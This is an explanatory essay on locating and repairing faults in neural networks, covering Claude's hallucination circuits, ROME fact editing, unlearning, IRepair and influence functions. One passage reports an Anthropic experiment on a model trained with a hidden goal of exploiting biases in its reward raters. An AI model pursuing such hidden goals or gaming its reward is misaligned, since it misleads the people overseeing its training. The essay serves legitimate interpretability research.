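Restricting researchers to linear maps avoids this problem. But Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks store some information in non-linear forms, which a linear map would miss. Simpler maps were enough for perfect accuracy as training progressed, but they see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be. A high score is therefore evidence for a description only if researchers have reason to believe that the network stores information in the way their map assumes.

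### A hallucination in Claude

Features have also helped researchers to explain why Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, sometimes *hallucinates*, or makes up information. *On the biology of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic researchers found features inside the model and traced how these strengthened or weakened one another.

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude apologised and said it could find no definite record of him. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that promoted this reply. Other features, which respond to any conversation between a user and the assistant, activated this group, so refusal appeared to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increased the group's activation further.

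When the user asked about Michael Jordan, Claude answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated others that the researchers called "known entity" and "known answer", and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features for the question about Batkin, and Claude named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical".

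The researchers then examined a hallucination that occurred without interference. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. It also declined, without interference, when asked the same question about a less well-known researcher.

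Some results did not fit so well. Activating the features for unfamiliar names did not make Claude refuse the question about Jordan. To see interesting effects, the researchers also had to change features by amounts that were large relative to their normal activations. They concluded that they had probably captured only part of the mechanism.

### What justifies the word "misfire"

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls this kind of event a "misfire" of the "known answer" circuit. It says the "known entity" feature might activate for a name that Claude recognises and then suppress the default refusal, "in this case incorrectly". "Misfire" and "incorrectly" both describe an error, but the experiments only identified a cause, and the same features were not said to misfire when they suppressed refusal for Jordan.

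Part of the justification comes from the output. Karpathy did not write the paper, and Anthropic trains Claude to decline when it does not know an answer. Without that aim, a guess could be acceptable. When the researchers ran the model as a plain text predictor, it continued "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". They considered this reasonable because such a sentence in the training data would probably end with a sport.

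The wrong output does not show which part of the network was wrong. If the features are supposed to indicate that Claude can answer the question, they should not have been active for Karpathy. If they are supposed to indicate a familiar name, they were correctly active, because Karpathy's name is familiar. The error is then in the connection that lets a familiar name suppress a refusal even when Claude does not know the answer.

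The experiments fit both accounts, since suppressing the features would bring back the refusal either way. The shop program raised the same difficulty, but there the answer depended on how the programmer had meant to divide the work between `rate` and `discount`, whereas nobody divided the work in Claude. Researchers could ask Claude many questions about Karpathy, including some it can answer, to see whether the features depend on the name or the question. That would show what the features do, but people would still have to decide how the features should behave.

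### From a description to a standard

This problem applies to recovered descriptions in general. In Turner's terms, such a description is a model and not a specification, because researchers correct the description when it does not match the network. If the adding network answered 13 where the proposed program gave 12, they would conclude that the chosen activations do not hold a + b, and would look elsewhere or propose a different program rather than repair the network.

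When a description of a network disagrees with the network itself, researchers count this against the description. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) sets out when researchers are "licensed" to call an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange intervention accuracy to measure how faithful a description is. A low score is evidence against the description, but does not show whether the network is working as it should.

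A perfect description would not reveal a bug either. Suppose researchers found the units behind the call filter's rule about early-morning calls, and their description passed every swap test. It would correctly predict that the filter blocks calls from the doctor's surgery, so comparing the description with the network would show no mismatch.

One reply to this objection is that people can adopt a description as a standard. In Turner's account, software developers do this when they turn their theory of what a client wants into a specification. Anthropic could likewise decide that the "known answer" features must be active only when Claude can answer the question. The features' activity in the Karpathy case would then be an error, and engineers would have to change the network.

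Researchers have already treated a description as a specification. The tiny network agreed with the proposed program in only 81.25% of swaps, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* trains it further to match the program. This raises its interchange intervention accuracy to 100%. The network's answers were already right and do not change, so its internal steps were wrong only by the standard the researchers had chosen.

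Engineers therefore need a reason to prefer a description to the network's actual behaviour before they adopt it as a standard. The description must also specify the correct behaviour in cases where the network fails, which people cannot learn by observing the network. To apply the rule about "known answer" features, engineers would need to determine independently which questions Claude can answer. They would also need to remove anything in the description that records unwanted behaviour, as people must with Daikon's conditions.

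### Networks whose parts have known roles

These requirements are easier to meet if people assign roles before training. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses *concept bottleneck models*, which must first calculate certain concepts and then base their answers on them. Experts choose the concepts and label them in the training examples. In one study of knee X-rays, a network's assessments of arthritis improved significantly when experts corrected some of its predictions about such concepts.

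An engineer can search this kind of network much as a programmer searches the shop program. If the network gives an X-ray the wrong value for a concept, the error arose by the time the network computed that value. If all the concept values are right but the final assessment is wrong, the error arose later. The method cannot narrow the search further, because the units within each stage have no intended values. The experts' concepts also do not transfer easily to other tasks, or sometimes even to other collections of data.

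Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program into the weights of a transformer, assigns roles in much more detail, so people know what each part is for. Suppose a network compiled to compute (a + b) + c held 8 in the place for a + b when a was 4 and b was 5. An engineer could call that value an error without any theory about the network. The engineer can compare the actual value with the intended one because this network, unlike an ordinary trained network, has source code.

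Researchers can also use networks with known parts to test whether localisation methods find the right components. Nobody has an authoritative list of the heads in GPT-2 small's circuit, so researchers can only check how well a proposed circuit reproduces the network's behaviour. In a network with a planted algorithm, they can count how many of the true components a method finds and how many others it wrongly includes.

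Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, describe InterpBench as a collection of tests of whether methods can recover algorithms planted in partly artificial transformers. They consider such tests valuable for improving the methods, but too tightly controlled to reveal much about the most advanced models. Failure on a planted algorithm exposes a clear weakness in a method, but a method that passes may still fail on a large network trained in the usual way, where several parts can do the same job.

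### When features do not behave like variables

A standard for a feature is useful only if the feature does the same job each time it is active. Lee and colleagues argue that many proposed features fall short of this in three ways.

Some features are *non-specific*, meaning that changing one alters several behaviours. In the shop program, changing the result of `rate` changes the discount and the price that depends on it. If this also changed the delivery address, a programmer would doubt that `rate` was only a discount rate, and could not safely use it to correct the price.

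Others are *inconsistent*, because the same change does not reliably have the same effect on similar inputs. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a sparse autoencoder and text in a chat format to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. The features that an autoencoder finds depend partly on its training text. An engineer who wrote a rule for the refusal feature in chats could not assume that the rule applied elsewhere.

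Features can also be *underdetermined*, meaning that the evidence fits more than one account of what causes a behaviour. Lee and colleagues imagine a network that translates the English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish with the masculine "El doctor", although the English does not give the doctor's gender. If every doctor in the training data was male and every man was a doctor, researchers who found a unit that makes the network choose "el" could not tell from this data whether the unit responds to doctors or to men.

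If the unit responds to doctors, the network is assigning a gender based on a profession, which its makers may regard as a bias. If the unit responds to men, its activity does not by itself show a bias. Both descriptions fit the training data equally well, but researchers could distinguish between them by testing sentences about female doctors and about men in other jobs.

Lee and colleagues write that "the debugging analogy collapses" when features have these problems. Debugging would require a stable part, predictable effects from changing it, and clear criteria for success. They do not rule out debugging models this way, and cite Sieve, a project that improved a model's results on a coding task by adjusting features for regular expressions (a notation for patterns in text). But they conclude that engineers cannot yet rely on changing sparse-autoencoder features to debug models.

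They also assess four families of methods by whether their claims can be proved false, hold up when repeated, and predict new behaviour:

| Method | Can be proved false | Holds up when repeated | Predicts new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

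These are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not run an experiment to compare the methods.

Štefánik and colleagues designed their competition to test prediction directly. Entrants receive a mathematics problem that a language model has solved and must predict whether the model would also solve altered versions of it. In early trials on one model, a probe was right 58% of the time (with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points), and a method based on the model's internal signs of confidence was right 69% of the time (about 10 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Neither method describes what the model's parts do, so a method that does describe them would have to beat these scores to show that its descriptions help.

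### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that researchers will ever obtain usable descriptions of a network's parts. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind might take up a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model.

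A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases that fit no simple rule, and these often carry the risks. For example, "Large orders get 10% off" summarises the shop program well and is right for almost every order, but the bug affects orders of exactly 80.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite the field's past results. A unit in BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern in sentences, but the pattern disappeared when researchers used a different collection of text. A method for highlighting the important parts of a picture gave almost the same results after researchers randomised some of the network's layers. A study of a 70-billion-weight version of Chinchilla took months, and the components it identified worked less well when the question format changed slightly. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders lower priority after they did worse than a simple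 method at detecting harmful intent.

The AI Frontiers essay recommends studying patterns across many units instead. *Representation engineering* finds a pattern associated with a trait such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens it. This may make a model safer even if no one understands its smaller parts. But it does not provide the missing specification, because people choose which trait to strengthen, and the method does not show which part of a failing run was wrong.

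Interpretability researchers had already addressed some of these points. Olah wrote in 2022 that a compiled operating system is also enormous, yet people can often understand one eventually. He expected networks to be at least as difficult and did not promise short explanations. The argument about terabytes is strong against a brief account of an entire model, but weaker against a long one or an account of a single behaviour. Similarly, a programmer can repair one function without understanding the whole program.

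Christopher Potts, who worked with Geiger on causal abstraction, responds to sceptics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He often encounters the view that as systems become more complex, so do their explanations, until the explanations are useless. In 2021 he and his colleagues offered their BERT experiment as evidence that a complex network could be explained causally. The network only partly matched their algorithm, and the sentences were artificial, so the experiment is limited evidence about much larger models.

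Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more work on interpretability in April 2025, a month before the critique appeared. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe him as hoping for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Anthropic also acknowledged that, even for short prompts, its methods captured only a fraction of what Claude computes, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result.

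The same Anthropic research includes an experiment that is closer to debugging. Researchers had trained a model with the hidden goal of exploiting supposed biases in the systems that rate its answers during training. One supposed bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. The researchers found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short chat prompts they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the chat format. Suppressing this and related features reduced the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to about 12%.

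This result counts against the critics' claim that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent", although the researchers already knew which goal they were looking for. They could also treat the features' influence on the poems as a fault without first working out what each feature should do, because they had planted the goal themselves and a second verse goes beyond a request for a one-line poem.

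## Whether a fault has one place in the weights

In one sense, training already locates faults by comparing intended and actual output. A programmer tracing a failure expects to find its cause in one place, but the gradient attributes part of the error to every weight that affected the output, and gradient descent changes all of those weights.

The fourth condition for locating a bug was that there is a place where a change removes the failure and leaves the rest of the system's behaviour intact. A trained network might have no such place, or so many that finding one is only weak evidence of where the fault was.

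### Two weights and one wrong answer

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two weights:

output = w₁ × w₂ × x

Suppose w₁ is 2, w₂ is 3 and the input x is 1. The output is 6, but the label says 8. With a loss of ½(output − target)², the gradients are

∂L/∂w₁ = (output − target) × w₂ × x = −2 × 3 = −6

∂L/∂w₂ = (output − target) × w₁ × x = −2 × 2 = −4

Both gradients are negative, so raising either weight slightly would lower the loss. An engineer could set w₁ to 8/3, set w₂ to 4, or change both, for example to 2.5 and 3.2. Neither weight is the defect, because each repair gives a network that outputs 8x for every input x, and no further test could show that one repair is better than another.

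A gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a weight, not how wrong the weight is, so the larger gradient for w₁ doesn't make it more likely to be the faulty weight either. That gradient is larger only because w₂ is the larger weight. A network with weights of 6 and 1 computes exactly the same outputs, but its gradients are −2 and −12, so the gradient for w₂ is now larger in magnitude.

A bug in a program can also have several possible repairs. In Zeller's sorting program, the choice between them depended on what the programmer took `size` to mean and on what other code relied on the function. Nobody gave w₁ a meaning, but other outputs may depend on it. Suppose the network also outputs 5 × w₁ × x, and its current value of 10 is correct. Raising w₁ to 8/3 would make that output wrong, while raising w₂ to 4 would leave it unchanged. This gives the engineer a reason to change w₂, but it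 doesn't show that w₂ caused the failure. If another correct output depended on w₂, changing either weight would make a correct output wrong.

### Why one weight serves many behaviours

Weights in large networks usually have many uses. One proposed reason is *superposition*, which Barez and colleagues define as a network encoding more features than its activations have dimensions (the individual numbers in an activation vector). *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small networks trained on artificial data. Superposition depends on the features being *sparse*, meaning that each is active for only a few inputs.

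Three features can share two units if their directions are spread evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To read a feature, the network multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces a negative sum with zero. If only A is active, the sums for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the network correctly reads 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both active, the activations are (0.5, 0.87), and the network reads A and B as 0.5 each instead of 1. Such interference is rare when features are sparse. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less interference.

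Now suppose a later unit applies weights u and v to these two activations. Before any cut-off at zero, its responses are

to A: u

to B: −0.5u + 0.87v

to C: −0.5u − 0.87v

The three responses always add up to zero, so no choice of u and v changes only one of them. An engineer who strengthens the unit's response to B also weakens its response to A or C.

Units that respond to several unrelated concepts are common, but Barez and colleagues caution that they don't by themselves prove superposition. A behaviour can also be *distributed*, meaning that it depends on many weights in different layers. Later layers may compensate for a missing one, as in the Hydra effect, so changing one component may not fix the failure.

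Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether this sharing makes repairs more harmful. They trained six language models, each with 254 million weights, on the same Wikipedia articles. They restricted biology articles to changing only a small reserved set of weights: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units in each layer. The restriction covered between none and all of the training steps, depending on the model, and the more steps it covered, the more separately the model represented biology.

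The researchers then applied three methods of *unlearning*, which try to remove specific knowledge from a trained network, and compared the models once each had lost the same amount of biology knowledge. Under two of the methods, the damage to other subjects was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. Under the third it was 1.3 times smaller, a difference within the margin of error. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may also have changed other properties of the models. But the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout, so the experiment is good evidence that shared structure is one cause of side effects.

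### Finding a fact and rewriting it

A single fact might still have its own place in the weights, even with so much sharing. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for such a place with *causal tracing*, a form of activation patching. In prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they added noise to the subject's name so that GPT-2 XL no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original activations at one position and layer.

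Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about the subject.

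To test this, they rewrote facts in the weights of one such block. They treated its second matrix of weights, W, as a memory. The activations for "Space Needle" form a key k, and the product Wk is the value that the block retrieves. The simplest way to make a key k* retrieve a new value v* is

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*) k*ᵀ / ‖k*‖²

Multiplying W_new by k* gives v*, as intended. For any other key k, the retrieved value moves by a fraction of the same change:

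fraction = (k* · k) / ‖k*‖²

If k* is (1, 0), the output for a key of (0, 1) doesn't change, but the output for a key of (0.6, 0.8) changes by 60% as much as the output for k*. Overlapping keys therefore cause side effects. Meng and colleagues reduce these by adjusting the formula using statistics on the keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. They call the method *ROME* (Rank-One Model Editing), after the mathematical form of the change.

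They tested it by inserting false statements, since a network could not already have learned those. The table gives the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, each made separately:

| | New answer beats the true one | Also when someone rewords the prompt | Similar subjects keep their true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22% | 25% | 78% |
| Ordinary further training of one layer | 100% | 88% | 40% |
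| ROME | 100% | 96% | 75% |

After an edit saying that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the network wrote that he had invented the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. But edits worked in only one direction. Changing what the network said about the Space Needle did not change its answer when it was asked to name Seattle's famous landmark. Volunteers also found the edited network's text somewhat less fluent than text produced with a rival method.

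Edits worked best in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the strongest effects on average. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that they had found where the network stores facts. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, in which case a fact's location would depend partly on chance during training.

### Whether tracing predicts where an edit works

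If a network stores a fact in a particular layer, that layer should be the best one to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time, instead of comparing averages. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For many facts, the strongest effects lay outside the layers that researchers usually edited. Then they used ROME to rewrite each fact at nine different layers, from the first to the last, and scored each edit:

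rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Here p is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raised it from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.99.

At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer to edit alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

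The relationship is weak partly because ROME succeeded at nearly every layer. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and other measures, including success on reworded prompts. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a fact or forcing the right answer after adding noise to the subject's name. Tracing results never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

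Layers may add information to the residual stream gradually, which would let an edit in one layer override what others contribute. Tracing shows which activations carry a fact during a run, whereas editing shows where a change can alter the answer. Likewise, in the two-weight network, an engineer can correct the output by changing w₁ without having shown that w₁ was wrong.

Some researchers now edit a layer without first tracing the fault to it. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in language models, applies ROME at a software package's default layer. Tracing can also give different layers for the same fact, depending on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that it traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 12, 16 or 20 of the same model. This evidence comes from only a handful of examples, but someone editing a single layer would have to choose among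 the three layers.

Other recent results limit Hase and colleagues' conclusion. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In one, LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In the other, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits worked well over a much wider range of layers. These figures compare layers, as Meng and colleagues did, so they don't show that tracing would pick the right layer for a particular fact. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) reports that selecting individual units to edit disturbs similar but unrelated facts less than tracing-based methods do, so part of the problem may be that tracing locates facts too coarsely.

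### Edits at random places

A stricter test compares the best possible edit at a suspected place with the best possible edit somewhere else. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, did this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads. Following earlier researchers, they chose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. They then shifted each head's activations by the average difference between its activations for true and false answers.

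At first the choice of heads seemed to matter. This edit made the model's answers more truthful while keeping them informative, whereas the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch repeated the comparison 16 times, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

But the procedure computes the edit from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, which could favour the chosen heads. So Wang and Veitch used training to search for the most effective edit at a given set of heads. At the chosen heads, this worked about as well as training the whole model to be truthful. At the same random heads as before, it often worked just as well. They then tried 24 single heads picked at random, and five were each enough on their own. None of the five had looked promising by the original test.

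These results concern one model and one broad trait, which might be easier to influence from many places than a single fact is. They still show that even a very small edit with an excellent result may provide no evidence of where the behaviour came from.

### When the location is known

Nobody knows where an ordinary network stores a fact, so researchers cannot check whether they have located it correctly. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing the locations in advance. They continued training models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights on texts about 1,200 invented people, with details such as phone numbers and birth cities. They split the people into six groups and, for each group, randomly chose 5% of the weights from a pool containing most of the model's weights. Each group's texts could change only the weights chosen for that group. Other texts could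 change every weight, as in normal training.

Boglioni and colleagues then used unlearning methods to try to remove information about some of the people. Current methods did well when judged by the models' answers. But they mostly changed the wrong weights, and *resurfacing attacks*, which try to draw out supposedly deleted information, could recover it. When the researchers gave a simple gradient-based method the right weights, it erased the information thoroughly and resisted the attacks much better.

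So location can matter even when edits elsewhere produce the right answers, because an edit in the wrong place may only hide a fault. The experiment doesn't show that facts in ordinary networks have such compact locations, since the researchers created these by restricting training. The reserved weights were also scattered at random, so they didn't form a recognisable part of the network.

Someone who edits a model's weights also puts the change in a known place. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the special form of ROME's change can show which layer was edited. An investigator can therefore trace tampering to a specific layer, as a programmer can trace a mistake to a line of code.

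### Side effects of edits

A repair must also leave the rest of the network's behaviour intact, except for answers that depend on the edited fact, and this is harder to check than whether one answer has changed. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the network's output should also place the tower in Italy. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that methods that change weights get fewer than half of such consequences right.

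An edit may not even change what the network treats as true. According to *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), a network edited to give a new answer after either "X is" or "X is not" tends to give that answer after both. The edit may therefore strengthen a link between words regardless of their meaning. Tests that only repeat or reword the original statement would miss this.

Damage also accumulates as more edits are made. *ManiEdit* (2026) made up to 500 edits, one after another, to a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. After 100 edits with AnyEdit or RECT, two earlier methods, the model's accuracy on three language tests had fallen almost to zero. With a third method, MOSE, accuracy fell that far after 500 edits. *Latent Knowledge Scalpel* (2025) found that making thousands of edits at once with MEMIT (a successor to ROME) or AlphaEdit substantially reduced performance in mathematics,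 judging sentiment and drawing inferences.

Both papers present a new method that largely avoids the damage, so there was an incentive to choose tests on which older methods fail. Their results also show the damage isn't inevitable. *FisherEdit* (2026) likewise reports only a small decline in general language modelling between 200 and 1,000 edits with its own method. *KLOD* (2026) suggests one source of the damage: each edit slightly shifts the probabilities of answers nobody meant to change, and these shifts may add up.

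### Slicing a language model

Failures such as abusive language aren't confined to one fact, so an engineer can't repair them by rewriting a single association. Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, adapted program slicing to this kind of fault. In a network, nearly every weight could affect the output, so a conventional slice would exclude almost nothing. IRepair instead selects the layer (which Imtiaz and colleagues call a block) to which the bad output is most sensitive. It works in a loop:

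1. Take a few examples of toxic text and compute the gradient of their loss for every weight.
2. Combine the gradients within each layer into one number, the square root of the sum of their squares, and select the layer with the largest.
3. Train only that layer, on harmless continuations of the same prompts.
4. Repeat with new examples, selecting a layer afresh each time.

A second version adds a penalty for changes to the model's predictions on ordinary text, which is meant to limit side effects.

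The researchers used 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations to repair three older language models with 0.8 to 1.6 billion weights. They then tested the models on 1,199 prompts known to provoke toxic text. An automatic classifier graded the answers from 0 to 100. To measure side effects, they used *perplexity*, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. The averages over the three models were:

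| | Toxicity | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 43.6 | 17.1 |
| Preference training of all weights (DPO) | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| IRepair | 8.0 | 18.6 |
| IRepair with the penalty | 4.9 | 19.0 |

IRepair removed more of the toxicity than DPO, a standard method, and did less damage, although perplexity still rose by about 8% without the penalty and 11% with it. The methods differed in learning rate as well as in where they made the repair. After tuning each method separately, the researchers trained IRepair with a learning rate 20 to 50 times as high as DPO's. They argue that changing only one layer at a time makes such large steps safe.

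To find out whether the choice of layer mattered, they also tried always training the layer that was most sensitive at the start, and always selecting the least sensitive layer. With the penalty in place, toxicity after repair was:

| Layer selected | GPT-2, 0.8 billion | GPT-2, 1.6 billion | GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive, selected afresh each time | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Most sensitive at the start, then fixed | 39.0 | 4.3 | 40.6 |
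| Least sensitive, selected afresh each time | 42.1 | 47.3 | 40.9 |

Repairing one fixed layer worked in only one of the three models. In that model, the most sensitive layer was about 28% more sensitive than the next, compared with 8% and 6.5% in the other two. Imtiaz and colleagues conclude that errors can be spread over several layers, and that another layer may become the most important once training has corrected the first. Sensitivity was still uneven, with the top fifth of layers scoring on average 121% to 1,138% higher than the rest, depending on the model.

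Imtiaz and colleagues describe these layers as the most "error-prone", but a large gradient shows only that a small change to the layer has a large effect on toxic text. That makes the layer a good place to train, whether or not the toxicity arose there. As the two-weight network shows, the gradient can be large because of the size of other weights. Imtiaz and colleagues didn't try selecting layers at random, which would have shown how much the ranking contributes beyond avoiding the least useful layers. Their evidence is also limited to toxicity in fairly small models with no training after the main phase.

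### What an edit shows about the fault

A successful local edit shows that the network's behaviour can be changed from that place, but not that the fault was there, because the edit may override whatever else made the output wrong. An engineer may still reasonably use the edit as a repair if its side effects are small. To argue that the place is special, researchers would have to show that comparable edits elsewhere fail, do more damage or leave the old behaviour easier to bring back.

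A failed edit is also weak evidence that the fault lies elsewhere, because other components may have compensated or the researcher may have chosen a poor edit. The random heads in Wang and Veitch's study seemed irrelevant until a better edit to them succeeded. In IRepair, repairing a fixed layer failed in two models, although that layer was the most sensitive to toxic text when the repair began.

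A trained network can therefore meet the fourth condition, at least roughly and for some faults, without having a defect in the programmer's sense. A programmer knows what each part of a program is for, and so can reject some repairs even though they work. An engineer comparing edits to a network has to choose by their effects, and can test those effects on only a small part of what the network does.

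## How faults are traced to training data and training choices

People choose a network's training data and objective and can change both, although they don't write its weights directly. An engineer who can't identify which weight makes the call filter block a doctor's call might still find the training examples that caused this.

### Data as source code

In his essay *Software 2.0* (2017), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argued that a neural network's source code consists of the dataset, which defines the desired behaviour, and the architecture, which gives a rough outline of the program. Training compiles them into the trained network, the counterpart of machine code. When a network fails on rare cases, its makers fix it by adding labelled examples of those cases instead of writing code.

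The analogy works well for a wrong label. A person can check whether a call was a nuisance, correct the label and retrain the model, much as a programmer corrects a line and recompiles.

In deep learning, comparing intended and actual behaviour works less well for tracing a failure to its origin, because the effect of a training example depends on all the other examples. In conventional software, the rules of the programming language determine what each line does, so `s > 80` makes the same comparison in a program of ten lines or a million.

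Suppose a shop trains a model with a single weight θ, and the model predicts θ days for every delivery. If the loss for an order that took y days is ½(θ − y)², training sets θ to the average of the recorded times. One recorded time is 12 days because of a typing error, and all the others are 2. With five orders, θ is 4, and removing the wrong record lowers it to 2. With 100 orders, θ is 2.1, and removing the same record lowers it by only 0.1.

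Training examples can also be redundant. If two web pages give the same wrong date for a battle, removing only one may not change a language model's answer, just as disconnecting one of the shop's two price databases may not change the price it shows. And if the call filter blocks calls from surgeries because the training data included too few of them, searching the existing examples won't find a wrong one, just as a program slice cannot contain a missing line.

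### What an influence function estimates

*Data attribution* methods try to measure how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Many estimate how the loss on that output would change if engineers retrained the network without that example. Retraining measures this change directly. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats it as the ground-truth definition of influence, but notes that it usually takes too much computation. Testing a million examples one at a time would take a million training runs.

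*Influence functions* estimate the answer from the network that engineers already have. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang adapted them to deep learning in 2017. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z)

Here z is the training example, z′ is the output under investigation (the *query*), and θ* stands for the trained weights. The other terms are:

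- ∇L(θ*, z), the gradient of the loss on the training example, which measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight.
- H, the *Hessian*, which describes how quickly the slopes of the average training loss change as the weights move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the example's pull into a movement of the weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the other examples hold the weights in place, and removing one example moves them only a little.
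- ∇L(θ*, z′), the gradient of the loss on the query, which converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss.

Dividing the score by the number of training examples gives the estimated change in the query's loss if z were removed from the training set. A positive score means the loss would rise, so z helped the network produce that output.

In the delivery model with 100 orders, the query is a new order that arrived after one day. Its gradient is 2.1 − 1 = 1.1, the wrong record's gradient is 2.1 − 12 = −9.9, and H is 1. The score is −10.89, so removing the record should lower the loss on the new order by about 10.89/100, or 0.109. Retraining without the record lowers the loss from 0.605 to 0.5, a fall of 0.105.

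The estimate is good here because the model meets the formula's assumptions that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss curves upwards on both sides. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that neural networks usually violate these assumptions, partly because developers rarely train until the weights settle. Researchers can adjust H to make the formula usable, but the result then estimates something other than the effect of retraining. They also have to approximate H, because it has a row and a column for every weight.

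Retraining gives a different network if the random seed or the order of the examples changes. *f-INE* (2025) reports that scores from three common attribution methods varied considerably when only the order changed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes predicting how a dataset affects the distribution of outputs across many training runs.

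### How accurate the estimates are

Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on GPT-2-type language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They picked a grammatical construction or a fact, removed the training sentences that contained it, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept the test questions that only the first model got right, since it had probably learned the answers from the removed sentences. They then used three influence methods to rank a sample of about 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten contained the construction or fact.

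For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten results contained the right construction. The best figure for reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", was 30%. For facts, it was 35% with a model trained on general text and 26% with one trained on Wikipedia. BM25, an ordinary text search that looks for shared words, scored 100% on reflexive pronouns but did worse than the best influence method on facts.

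Many of the other sentences were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" might help a model complete "the boy hurt himself". With the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences for facts mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France. The project took 1,730 GPU hours, including failed runs, for models far smaller than the commercial ones.

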